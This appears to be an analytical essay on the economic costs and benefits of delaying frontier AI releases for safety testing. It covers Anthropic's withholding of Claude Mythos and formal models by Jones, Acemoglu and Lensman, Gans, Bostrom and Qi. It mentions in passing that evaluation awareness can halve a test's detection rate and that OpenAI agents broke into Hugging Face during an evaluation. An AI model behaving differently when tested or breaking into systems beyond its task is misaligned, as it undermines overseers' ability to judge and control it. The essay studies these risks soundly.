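Heavy users, by contrast, lose something from the first day of a delay. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers who have already built AI into their work evidently move to new models quickly.

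### Medicine and cyber defence

A delay of a few months matters much more in some uses than on average. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year and a new treatment would save half of them, a three-month delay means that 12,500 more people die. If most of them were retired, their deaths would barely affect measured output.

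Delaying a model by three months may delay a treatment by less than that. New drugs spend years in clinical trials, and a shortage of patients or equipment may be what holds up a laboratory's work. Patients wait the full three months longer only when researchers are waiting for the model. A developer can also reduce the loss by giving medical researchers early access while it continues its tests.

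In cyber defence, a delay can destroy a benefit instead of postponing it. If a new model helps a hospital's security staff find a flaw before attackers do, they have time to repair it, but they lose that advantage once attackers have an equally good model.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from February to June 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that the company was waiting for stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the model in the meantime. By October, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The partners had a few months' head start, and other defenders had less.

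The model Anthropic released in June, Fable 5, offered customers only part of what Mythos could do. It blocks requests in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity and passes most of them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). For security engineers and biologists who work in those areas, part of the delay continued after the release. The restrictions also let everyone else use the model sooner than if Anthropic had waited until it could safely offer all of it.

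AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos, argues that the company should probably have released it soon after training. Public release brings in a wider range of defenders, and according to the post, a limited release misses most of the benefit. Public release also lets people outside the company learn what the newest models can do, which gives society longer to adapt than if developers save up their improvements and release them in large jumps.

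The author concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and calls the recommendation tentative. It depends on the author's judgement that models at the level of Mythos carry little risk of catastrophe. Such models could still enable smaller harms, such as break-ins at individual hospitals, which Anthropic's cyber safeguards may have prevented.

### What Anthropic gave up

A developer that delays a release can lose revenue, customers and its lead over rivals. Amodei said in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by withholding Mythos. He counted this among nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. In his November essay, he said Anthropic had also given up revenue at many points. He was defending the company's record both times, which gave him a reason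 to stress the sacrifice, and he didn't give a dollar figure in either statement.

It is unclear from Anthropic's sales figures what the delay cost. The Los Angeles Times reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Yeni Şafak reports that sales grew 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. The two reports together imply sales of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Ordinary customers could not use a Mythos-class model, Anthropic's best, for about ten of the second quarter's thirteen weeks, yet sales grew faster that quarter than in the third, after the release.

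Sales might have grown even faster with Mythos on the market, but other things also changed between the two quarters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and attributes the slowdown partly to strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and customers' dislike of several Claude models.

When Anthropic released Fable 5, its sales were running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $3.9 billion a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. If selling a better model would have raised revenue by a tenth, each month of delay cost the company about $390 million in revenue.

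Several things reduce the loss that Anthropic can put down to safety:

- It may not have had enough computing power to offer Mythos widely. Richard Whaling of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs told Fortune (2026) that he suspected a "resource limitation", because Mythos seemed to be many times larger and more expensive to run than Claude Opus. Anthropic could not have earned revenue from customers it had no capacity to serve.
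- A company can use a model that it doesn't sell. In August, Anthropic was making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).
- The limited release may have won customers. Fortune suggested that working with partners on cyber defence could improve Anthropic's standing with large businesses.

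In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were costly but thinks that considerations other than caution forced Anthropic to make several of them. If Anthropic would have held Mythos back anyway, the cost of doing so can't be attributed to caution.

Anthropic's lead was also short-lived. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by only about four months, which is as long as Anthropic withheld Mythos. The price of processing text has also fallen 97% since the end of 2024.

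A developer earns the most from a new model in the first months, before rivals catch up and prices drop. For society, those months are often the least valuable, because most firms have not yet adapted to the model. This difference is one source of the first-mover advantage that tempts developers to release early. Society also loses almost nothing when a customer switches to a rival's equally good model during a delay, even though the developer loses the whole sale.

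### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described these risks more formally in its share prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. In a passage that Yeni Şafak quotes, it warned that safety precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. The precautions might also affect revenue growth and business results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company also warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

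Late revenue is a particular problem for Anthropic. Most of its customers pay according to how much they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains. Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026, and it owes that money even if a delay slows its growth.

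The company could still afford a short delay. At the end of June it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Mowshowitz. A few months of slower sales are therefore unlikely to threaten its survival, though losing customers permanently would be more serious.

In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors about the opposite risk, releasing a model too early. It said that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, that it might get them wrong, and that poor management of safety risks could damage its brand and finances. A hasty release can therefore harm the developer too, although the developer bears only part of the harm.

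A company lists risks in a prospectus partly to protect itself from investor lawsuits, so it has reason to include even unlikely ones. The warnings are good evidence that Anthropic regards delay as a commercial risk, but they don't show how large the risk is. The share price doesn't show this either. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day its six-week training delay made the news. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see the delay as a cost, but also notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

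### How much growth to want

In *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (Project Syndicate, 2026), the economist Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asks how much productivity growth a society should want. Small differences in the growth rate have large effects over time. American living standards would double in 24 years at the 3% annual growth of the 1990s internet boom, but in 47 years at the 1.5% that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

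Fast growth also does damage. During the British Industrial Revolution, average wages stagnated or fell for at least two decades, and many workers who lost their jobs struggled for years to find others. Strain thinks many people in the American Rust Belt would have preferred slower growth in recent decades, because fewer factory jobs would have disappeared. But he adds that people alive today should be glad their ancestors did not hold back electrification and mass production.

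He answers that the benefits of productivity growth as fast as 5% or 6% a year "would clearly outweigh the costs". He believes rich countries can absorb the disruption because they now have safety nets and wider access to education, which eighteenth-century Britain lacked. This is a judgement about institutions, and he acknowledges that even his favourable view of how the United States handled the computer age is controversial.

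If AI raised productivity growth from 1.5% to 5%, as Strain hopes, a three-month delay in the whole path would lower output by about 0.9% in each later year. That is some $260 billion a year, seven times the loss in the 0.5-point case. Living standards would still double in a little over 14 years, about two months later than without the delay.

Strain weighs growth against lost jobs, lower wages and social unrest. A developer that delays a release to test for dangerous abilities is trying to prevent a different kind of harm, such as an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon, and a safety net offers little protection against that. But Strain also says that a society must first choose its goal, which could be the fastest growth or making the worst outcome as good as possible. A society that wants the fastest growth would accept a delay only if it expected a disaster to reduce growth more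 than the delay would. One that cares most about the worst outcome would wait much longer, even for a small reduction in the danger.

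## How much growth is worth giving up for lower risk

Holding back one model for three months costs about $15 billion if the model would add 0.2% to US output. Testing during those months pays for itself when it prevents, on average, more harm than that:

chance of danger × detection rate × harm avoided > cost of delay

Suppose the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the test catches 80% of dangerous models, as in the earlier example. The test then has a 4% chance of preventing the harm, so the harm must exceed $375 billion to justify the delay. If evaluation awareness halves the detection rate to 40%, the harm must exceed $750 billion.

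US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, $375 billion is equivalent to 37,500 deaths. An AI-assisted break-in at one hospital would do far less damage than that, while a pandemic like Covid-19, which Jones says killed 1.3 million Americans, would cause about 35 times that many deaths.

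The rule leaves out the cost of delaying harmless models that a test flags by mistake. The example test flags 10% of harmless models. If the developer delays each of these for another year, at a cost of $60 billion a year, false alarms add an expected $5.7 billion to the cost of testing. This raises the break-even harm from $375 billion to about $520 billion.

The rule also assumes that the test prevents the harm permanently. If a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model, the test has only postponed the attack. If half the harm happens later anyway, the break-even figure doubles to a little over $1 trillion. Postponement still has some value, because hospitals can use the time to repair their systems.

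Nor does the rule allow for flags that nobody acts on, or for the value to customers of faults that testing helps to fix.

The rule is hardest to apply to the worst harms, because no sum of money makes up for everyone's death. Faster growth could also save lives by speeding up medical research. Several economists and a philosopher have modeled this tradeoff.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year, about five times the US average over the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a small chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use the AI, and it should continue as long as:

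yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life < yearly growth

Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year each, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, the risk from another year of AI is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That year also raises consumption by 10%, so society should continue. But people value their lives more as they get richer. Once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the loss equals the gain and society should stop.

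How soon that happens depends on the curvature of the utility function, γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so satisfaction can never pass a certain ceiling. On Jones's figures, that ceiling is 7 units and an average American today has 6, so infinite wealth would add one unit, while extinction would take away all six.

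With a 1% yearly risk and γ at 1, the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold, and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. With γ at 2, society should stop using it after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. With γ at 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years, with an accumulated risk of 2%.

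If the yearly risk is 2%, the first year of use raises consumption by 10% but carries a risk equivalent to losing 12% of it, so society should not use the AI at all, even with γ at 1. If the yearly risk is 1%, society should use it for 40 years. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and nobody can currently measure a difference of one percentage point.

In a second version, Jones calculates the largest one-time chance of extinction that would be worth accepting to use the AI, instead of guessing the risk. The alternative is never using the AI and growing at 2% a year.

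| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For γ of 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies little more risk than 10% growth does, because both bring utility close to its upper limit. Longer lives justify much more risk. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, and they are the same kind of benefit that extinction would take away.

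Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite wealth but no medical gains, and γ is 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer.

The model also implies that people with different incomes will disagree about how much risk to accept. People in poor countries have more to gain from higher consumption, so they would rationally accept more risk than the rich.

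A cutoff of 29% means that taking a 29% risk is as good as never using AI. It doesn't mean that society should take that risk if three months of work could lower it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until further work no longer makes the AI safer, and to apply his calculation then.

Testing can change the answer in his model. Suppose that a "dangerous" AI model in the earlier example would certainly cause extinction. An untested model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, just above the 4.9% cutoff if γ is 2. Passing the 80% test lowers the chance to 1.2%, which is low enough whether γ is 2 or 3. Passing the 40% test lowers it only to 3.4%, which is low enough if γ is 2 but not if γ is 3.

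*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) added the option of a pause to Jones's model. According to an August 2025 correction, a coding error had hidden some of the best answers, and pausing is worthwhile in some cases after all.

### Paying to reduce the risk

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income each year could be justified, depending on how much of the risk the money removes.

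Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of output in response to a disease with a roughly 0.3% risk of death. He concedes that few people think 4% was the ideal amount, but the comparison shows that a rich country will accept a large economic loss to reduce a risk smaller than the one many AI researchers see in AI. In a survey of more than 2,500 of them, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though these estimates are opinions rather than measurements.

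In his main example, Jones uses a lower figure, a 1% chance of extinction over ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. Because people would be ten years older when the danger arrives, he values the rest of an average life at about 120 years of consumption.

Halving a 1% risk is then worth 0.6 years of output. A rough formula subtracts 0.2 because the spending works imperfectly, which gives spending of 40% of output a year. The formula is unreliable for such large amounts. The exact solution is to spend 15.8% of output a year for ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%.

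Jones also drew the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges, with the risk between 0% and 2%. The best spending level averaged more than 8% of output and was at least 1% in most cases. It was zero in some cases, mainly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

None of these figures accounts for future generations. *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter's summary of the paper, reports that including them raises the main answer to 29.5% of output. It gives 5.9% if the measures cut the risk by 20% instead of 50%.

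Under the earlier assumptions, a permanent three-month wait for every new model would cost $37.5 billion a year, or about 0.125% of US output. That looks small beside the 1% Jones thinks society should be willing to pay, which would be $300 billion, or eight times as much.

The weak point in Jones's analysis is that he has no data on how much each billion dollars spent on safety lowers the chance of extinction, so he assumes a wide range of values.

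### Waiting while society learns

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study a wider range of harms, including disinformation, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks. They ask how quickly different parts of the economy should adopt a new technology, rather than when a developer should release one model.

In the model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove language models from the classroom even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

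Society learns about the danger simply by waiting, because each year without a disaster is mild evidence that the technology is safe. In the paper's numerical example, the technology starts with a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to 8.4% after 20 years without one and 3.3% after 40.

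A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss is:

chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if stuck

The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt the new technology first. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as society becomes more confident. The technology should take about 40 years to spread to every sector if it improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and nearly 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

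In Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis, a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that damage grows with the technology's power, which makes getting stuck with a more powerful one worse. Faster growth also makes a short delay less important, because more of the benefit lies far in the future. The result would not hold for an AI model that became more productive without becoming more harmful.

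The timetable is also long because the new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one, so using it early brings no gain. With 0.6 points of extra growth, no sector switches for about 18 years under the paper's formula. A technology that was clearly better from the start would spread sooner.

Private firms switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this by taxing the use of the technology in each sector by the expected damage that firms ignore. The tax would be highest in sectors where firms ignore the most damage and would find it hardest to switch back. The government would need detailed knowledge of each sector to set the tax.

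A single tax rate for the whole economy is simpler, but it may lead sectors to adopt AI in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Under a single rate, those companies might still be among the first to adopt the technology.

The government could instead ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let firms in other sectors choose whether to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox. They prove that when firms in every sector ignore some of the damage, at least one such arrangement is better than no regulation. They also find that combining it with a tax is generally better still. Anthropic did something similar when it released Fable 5 with most biology and cybersecurity requests blocked, although it chose the restricted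 areas itself.

### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, mainly for simplicity, they say. The economist Joshua Gans replaced that assumption and got a different answer.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models AI adoption over two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. If no one uses AI during a delay, the government is therefore as uncertain afterward as it was before.

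Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period and has a 26% chance of being harmful, in which case it does damage of 4. The expected result over one period is 1 − 26% × 4 = −0.04, so a government that ignored the value of learning would not allow the technology.

Full use in the first period has an expected loss of 0.04, but it also shows whether the technology is harmful. If it is, the government withdraws it. If it isn't, which is 74% likely, society gains another 1 in the second period. If later benefits count at 90% of their value, this adds an expected 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.67, far more than the expected loss. The government should allow full use at once, since waiting would bring no benefit or information.

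Society should be more careful if it can't reverse adoption. In this example, the government should begin by allowing use in about 47% of the economy. A more optimistic government, which puts the chance of harm at 20%, should begin with about 69%. Without the prospect of learning, the first government would allow no use and the second would allow full use. These figures come from Gans's basic payoff function, but some of the thresholds printed in the January 2024 manuscript don't follow from it.

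Gans contrasts learning from use with "lab learning", in which researchers can find harms before anyone adopts the technology. The table shows how each kind of learning affects early use. An optimist here is a government that would allow the technology even with no chance to learn more about it, and a pessimist is one that would not.

| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
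|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; can be faster for a pessimist |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

Gans therefore accepts the case for delay when researchers can learn in a laboratory and adoption is hard to reverse. He also thinks governments should try to improve laboratory tests, which may be the cheapest way to learn.

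He adds that governments can prepare to limit the damage, for example by investing in cybersecurity, social security and ways to check whether records are genuine. If society can repair a harm cheaply, it has less need to discover the harm early. He would also fund alternative designs for AI, so that society can switch to a safer one if the leading design proves harmful.

The argument applies to some harms more than others. Gans points out that laboratories can find direct effects but not those that arise when many people change their behaviour. If AI can do their assignments, students might stop studying or might find new ways to learn with it, and testing the model would not show which. Job losses and the spread of disinformation also depend on how millions of people respond. He is largely right about these harms, and three months of testing before release would reveal little about them.

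A company can discover that a model is skilled at computer break-ins without releasing it. OpenAI did so when its agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Researchers can also use a controlled trial to study whether a model helps people make biological weapons, though the trial with 153 beginners was slow and imprecise. In public use, the first clear evidence of danger might be an attack.

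Developers can find other faults through real work without a public release. OpenAI found some through limited use by its own staff. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 50,000 conversations has a more than 99% chance of revealing it. Gans assumes that learning rises in proportion to use, which is too pessimistic about small trials like these. A limited release could provide much of the information that a full release would, with much less risk.

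In Gans's model, caution is also better when the possible damage is very large. If the damage in the example were 1,000 times the benefit, instead of four times, immediate full use would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below about 0.2%. That threshold applies even if society can withdraw the technology afterward, because withdrawal can't undo the damage of the first period. Gans focuses mainly on harms that have precedents, such as job losses and misinformation, and his case for speed is strongest for those harms.

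### The lives lost by waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures the harm of delay in deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could prevent most deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people already alive.

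He first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. A launch would then raise life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

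Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the AI safer. Each year of waiting costs about 2.5% of the population, who die before they can benefit. Waiting is worthwhile while the risk from the launch is falling faster than people are dying. If the initial risk is *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, and the yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after it, the best delay in years is:

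(1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Putting numbers into the formula gives these delays:

| Initial risk of extinction | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

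If researchers reduce risk faster, it can make sense to wait longer, because each month of waiting lowers the risk more, or to wait less, because they finish the work sooner. When the initial risk is 5%, waiting makes sense only if researchers reduce it quickly.

The same reasoning applies to the three-month test. About 0.6% of people would die while they waited. If a dangerous model would cause extinction, the test with an 80% detection rate would prevent four percentage points of risk, more than six times as much. But if only 0.5% of models were dangerous, it would prevent 0.4 points, and more people would die during the wait than the test would save. These figures leave out the longer wait for models that the test flags.

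Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the real system and use it to speed up their work, so he expects safety to improve quickly at first, then more slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts between a few months and a few years. Speeding up earlier development to reach that stage sooner can also be worthwhile.

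He also models safety tests that show whether a system is clearly dangerous but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even these crude tests help, because developers can launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, which a fixed waiting period doesn't allow. The benefit depends on whether the people in charge are willing to change their plans based on the results.

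Old and sick people benefit from an earlier launch of superintelligence, while young people have time to wait for a safer one. Medical progress by other means would reduce the losses from waiting. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they might reasonably prefer to wait 50 years.

His choice of whose interests to count matters more than any of these. Many people alive today care whether humanity continues after they die, but he gives that no weight in his main models. He considers people's concern for their relatives, and thinks the wish to protect grandchildren roughly cancels the wish to save grandparents. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

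The figure of 1,400 years is also speculative, and almost all the harm from delay in his model comes from losing the chance of such a long life. A three-month delay to an ordinary new AI model in 2026 would probably delay a cure for ageing by much less than three months.

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may refuse another one when they need it. Development may move to less careful companies or to the military. Hardware may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary ban may also become permanent. He sees fewer of these dangers when a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

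### The assumptions that divide the authors

Much of the gap between the risks Jones and Bostrom find acceptable, 4.9% and 97%, comes from what they expect AI to provide. If AI brings only money, and money matters less as people get richer, little risk is worth taking. Jones shows that a society that doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50% if AI doubled life expectancy. Bostrom's formula also gives 50% if people have 80 years left instead of 40. He gets 97% by assuming they have 1,400 years left.

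Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about harm by waiting, which makes delay useful, especially when adoption is hard to reverse. Gans instead assumes that society learns only from use, so delay postpones both the benefits and the discovery of harm. Bostrom adds a third possibility, in which researchers reduce the risk by working on the system before anyone deploys it. Of the three, this is the closest to a check before release.

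They also consider different disasters. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the damage in an affected sector is one to five times its output, and the rest of the economy carries on. In the models of Jones and Bostrom, the disaster kills everyone. An argument for learning from mistakes can be sound in the first case, but it doesn't apply in the second because nobody is left to learn.

Better evidence could narrow some of these disagreements. Developers can record which faults their testers found before release, which appeared in a limited release, and which only the public discovered. Those records would show how much a developer learns from another month of testing, and for which harms Gans is right that it learns almost nothing. Nobody can observe how long people would live with superintelligence, though, and economists are unlikely to settle how much weight future generations deserve.

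## Why competing developers release too early

Each developer might prefer to test for longer but fear that a rival will release first. Economists call this a preemption game. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies the idea to frontier AI. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Qi marks it "preliminary and incomplete".

### A race between two firms

Two firms start work on the same day. Each firm's AI model improves with time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and each firm decides when to release. A firm earns:

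market share × quality on release × e^(−*rt*)

Here *t* is the release date and *r* is the discount rate, which makes later income worth less. The first firm to release gets more than half the market, a share α, and the second gets the rest. A poor model also harms outsiders. That harm doesn't reduce either firm's profit, but it counts against social welfare with a weight λ.

In Qi's worked example, quality is 1 − e^(−*t*) and harm is (1 − quality)², so a perfect model causes no harm. Suppose *r* is 0.1, α is 0.6 and λ is 1. If one unit of time is a year, income loses about 10% of its value for each year it is delayed.

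A firm with no rival waits as long as quality is growing by more than 10% a year. It releases at 2.40 years, with quality at 91% of the maximum.

Suppose that two rivals both plan to release at time 2.40, when each would earn 0.36. If one releases a day earlier, it takes 60% of the market and earns 0.43, so the other plans to release a day before that, and so on. The undercutting stops when the first model would be so poor that releasing it earns no more than releasing second. The second firm no longer has to release before its rival, so it can wait until 2.40 and earn 0.29. Releasing first also earns 0.29 at time 0.72, so the race ends there, with quality at 51%.

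| | Release date | Quality | Harm from each release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | 0.72 | 51% | 0.24 |
| One firm | 2.40 | 91% | 0.008 |
| Best for society | 2.64 | 93% | 0.005 |

The firm without a rival also pays nothing for the harm its model causes, but it releases only slightly too early, so almost all the damage in this example comes from competition. This is because Qi assumes that whatever makes a model better for customers also makes it safer for everyone else.

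Qi has both firms releasing at 0.72, which is not quite right, because each would then earn 0.24 and either could do better by waiting until 2.40. With these payoffs, one firm rushes and the other releases much later. This weakens one of the paper's empirical claims, that rivals should release at about the same time. Qi supports that claim by citing the four leading models that came out within two weeks in November 2025.

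In Qi's analysis, more competitors lead to earlier releases. With a third firm, the first release moves up to 0.28, when quality is only 25%. Qi calls this the "concentration paradox", because breaking up a concentrated market would make releases less safe. The result depends on the first firm still taking 60% of the market however many rivals it has. If a crowded market left less for the winner, the effect would be smaller. The European Union's top antitrust enforcer takes the opposite view, that competition reduces the risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

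### Four remedies

Qi compares release standards, taxes, voluntary commitments and waiting periods. The paper illustrates them with α at 0.7. With α at 0.6, its formulas give these results for the first three, if both firms release on the same date:

| Remedy | Release date | Quality | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 51% | 0.03 |
| Tax on expected harm | 1.05 | 65% | 0.36 |
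| Credible voluntary commitment | 2.40 | 91% | 0.70 |
| Release standard | 2.64 | 93% | 0.71 |

The release standard comes first because it removes the reason to rush. If both firms must reach 93% quality before release, neither can get ahead by releasing a worse model. But the regulator has to know what quality to require and how to measure it. Qi notes that European standards bodies have repeatedly missed deadlines for the technical standards under the EU's AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may simply delay releases. Firms may also release earlier in countries without the standard.

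A tax makes a poor model less profitable but doesn't reduce the reward for releasing first, so it closes only about half of the gap. Qi would combine the tax with a standard.

Voluntary commitments do almost as well as a standard if the firms keep them. Each firm earns 0.36 by waiting until 2.40, compared with 0.29 in the race, so both have reason to sign. But a firm that breaks the agreement just before that date earns 0.43, 20% more than by keeping it. With α at 0.7, that gain rises to 40%. The commitment therefore holds only if the firms can see each other's behaviour and punish a breach.

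### Do waiting periods make models worse?

Qi ranks waiting periods last, below doing nothing. Under the rule in the paper, a firm announces that its model is finished, stops improving it, and releases it after a fixed wait. Qi argues that firms will still want to release on the same date as before, so they will announce earlier, with a less finished model. With a wait of 0.36, they would announce at 0.36 instead of 0.72, and quality would fall from 51% to 30%.

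The proof does not support this. If Δ is the length of the wait and a firm announces at time *a*, it earns:

market share × quality at *a* × e^(−*r*(*a* + Δ))

The wait multiplies these earnings by e^(−*r*Δ), whether the firm is first or second, so a wait of 0.36 lowers both amounts by 3.5%. A firm decides when to announce by comparing the two amounts, and lowering both by the same proportion doesn't change its decision. In the appendix, Qi divides out the common factor and states that the original condition remains. That condition still puts the announcement at 0.72, but the next sentence of the proof moves it forward by the length of the wait.

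Under the paper's own payoffs, quality stays at 51% and the release time moves from 0.72 to 1.08. Society gets the same model later, which reduces a small net benefit by 3.5%. The claim that any wait leaves society worse off is also wrong, because when α is 0.7, the rushed releases do more harm than good by Qi's figures, and postponing them is an improvement.

Firms would announce earlier if the rule let them keep improving the model during the wait. They could declare it finished at 0.36, continue working on it, and release the same 51% model at 0.72. The rule would then change nothing, unless the wait was longer than 0.72. Qi says quality would rise in this case, but that doesn't follow either. The rule's effect depends on whether the wait starts when a firm announces the model or when it freezes it.

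A waiting period could still lower quality in a way the proof leaves out. If an exempt foreign rival is about to release, a firm that wants to release first has to freeze its model sooner. In a remark, Qi presents the result more cautiously, as one way waiting periods can fail rather than a case against all of them. Qi also points to China, where generative AI services have needed a security assessment before release since August 2023, but the paper has no data on whether models there became worse.

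### When better models are more dangerous and tests reveal something

Two of Qi's assumptions limit what the analysis can show about testing before release. The first is that better models are safer. This is reasonable for faults that customers also dislike, such as fabricated records. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta relies on the same idea when he argues, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, that customers will never buy a dangerous product, so developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour themselves. But skill at finding security flaws makes a model more valuable to its buyers and more dangerous to hospitals that never bought it. For abilities like that, longer development can increase the harm, and a minimum quality standard would not help.

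The second assumption is that everyone already knows how harmful a model of a given quality will be. Under this assumption, nobody learns anything by waiting, so delaying the release of a finished model has only drawbacks. The purpose of testing before release, however, is to find out something the developer doesn't know. Qi concedes that a delay could be worthwhile if it helped to separate good models from bad ones.

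Older work on AI races mostly studies questions other than when to release. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016), as Qi describes it, competitors choose whether to invest in safety. *AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), does include the choice of release date, and it is a better guide to testing than Qi's work because it adds what Qi leaves out. Each of two firms can release now or test first and release later. A release shows whether the technology is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Testing also gives information, which may be imperfect. Because the firms build their models in similar ways, a danger in one makes a danger in the other more likely.

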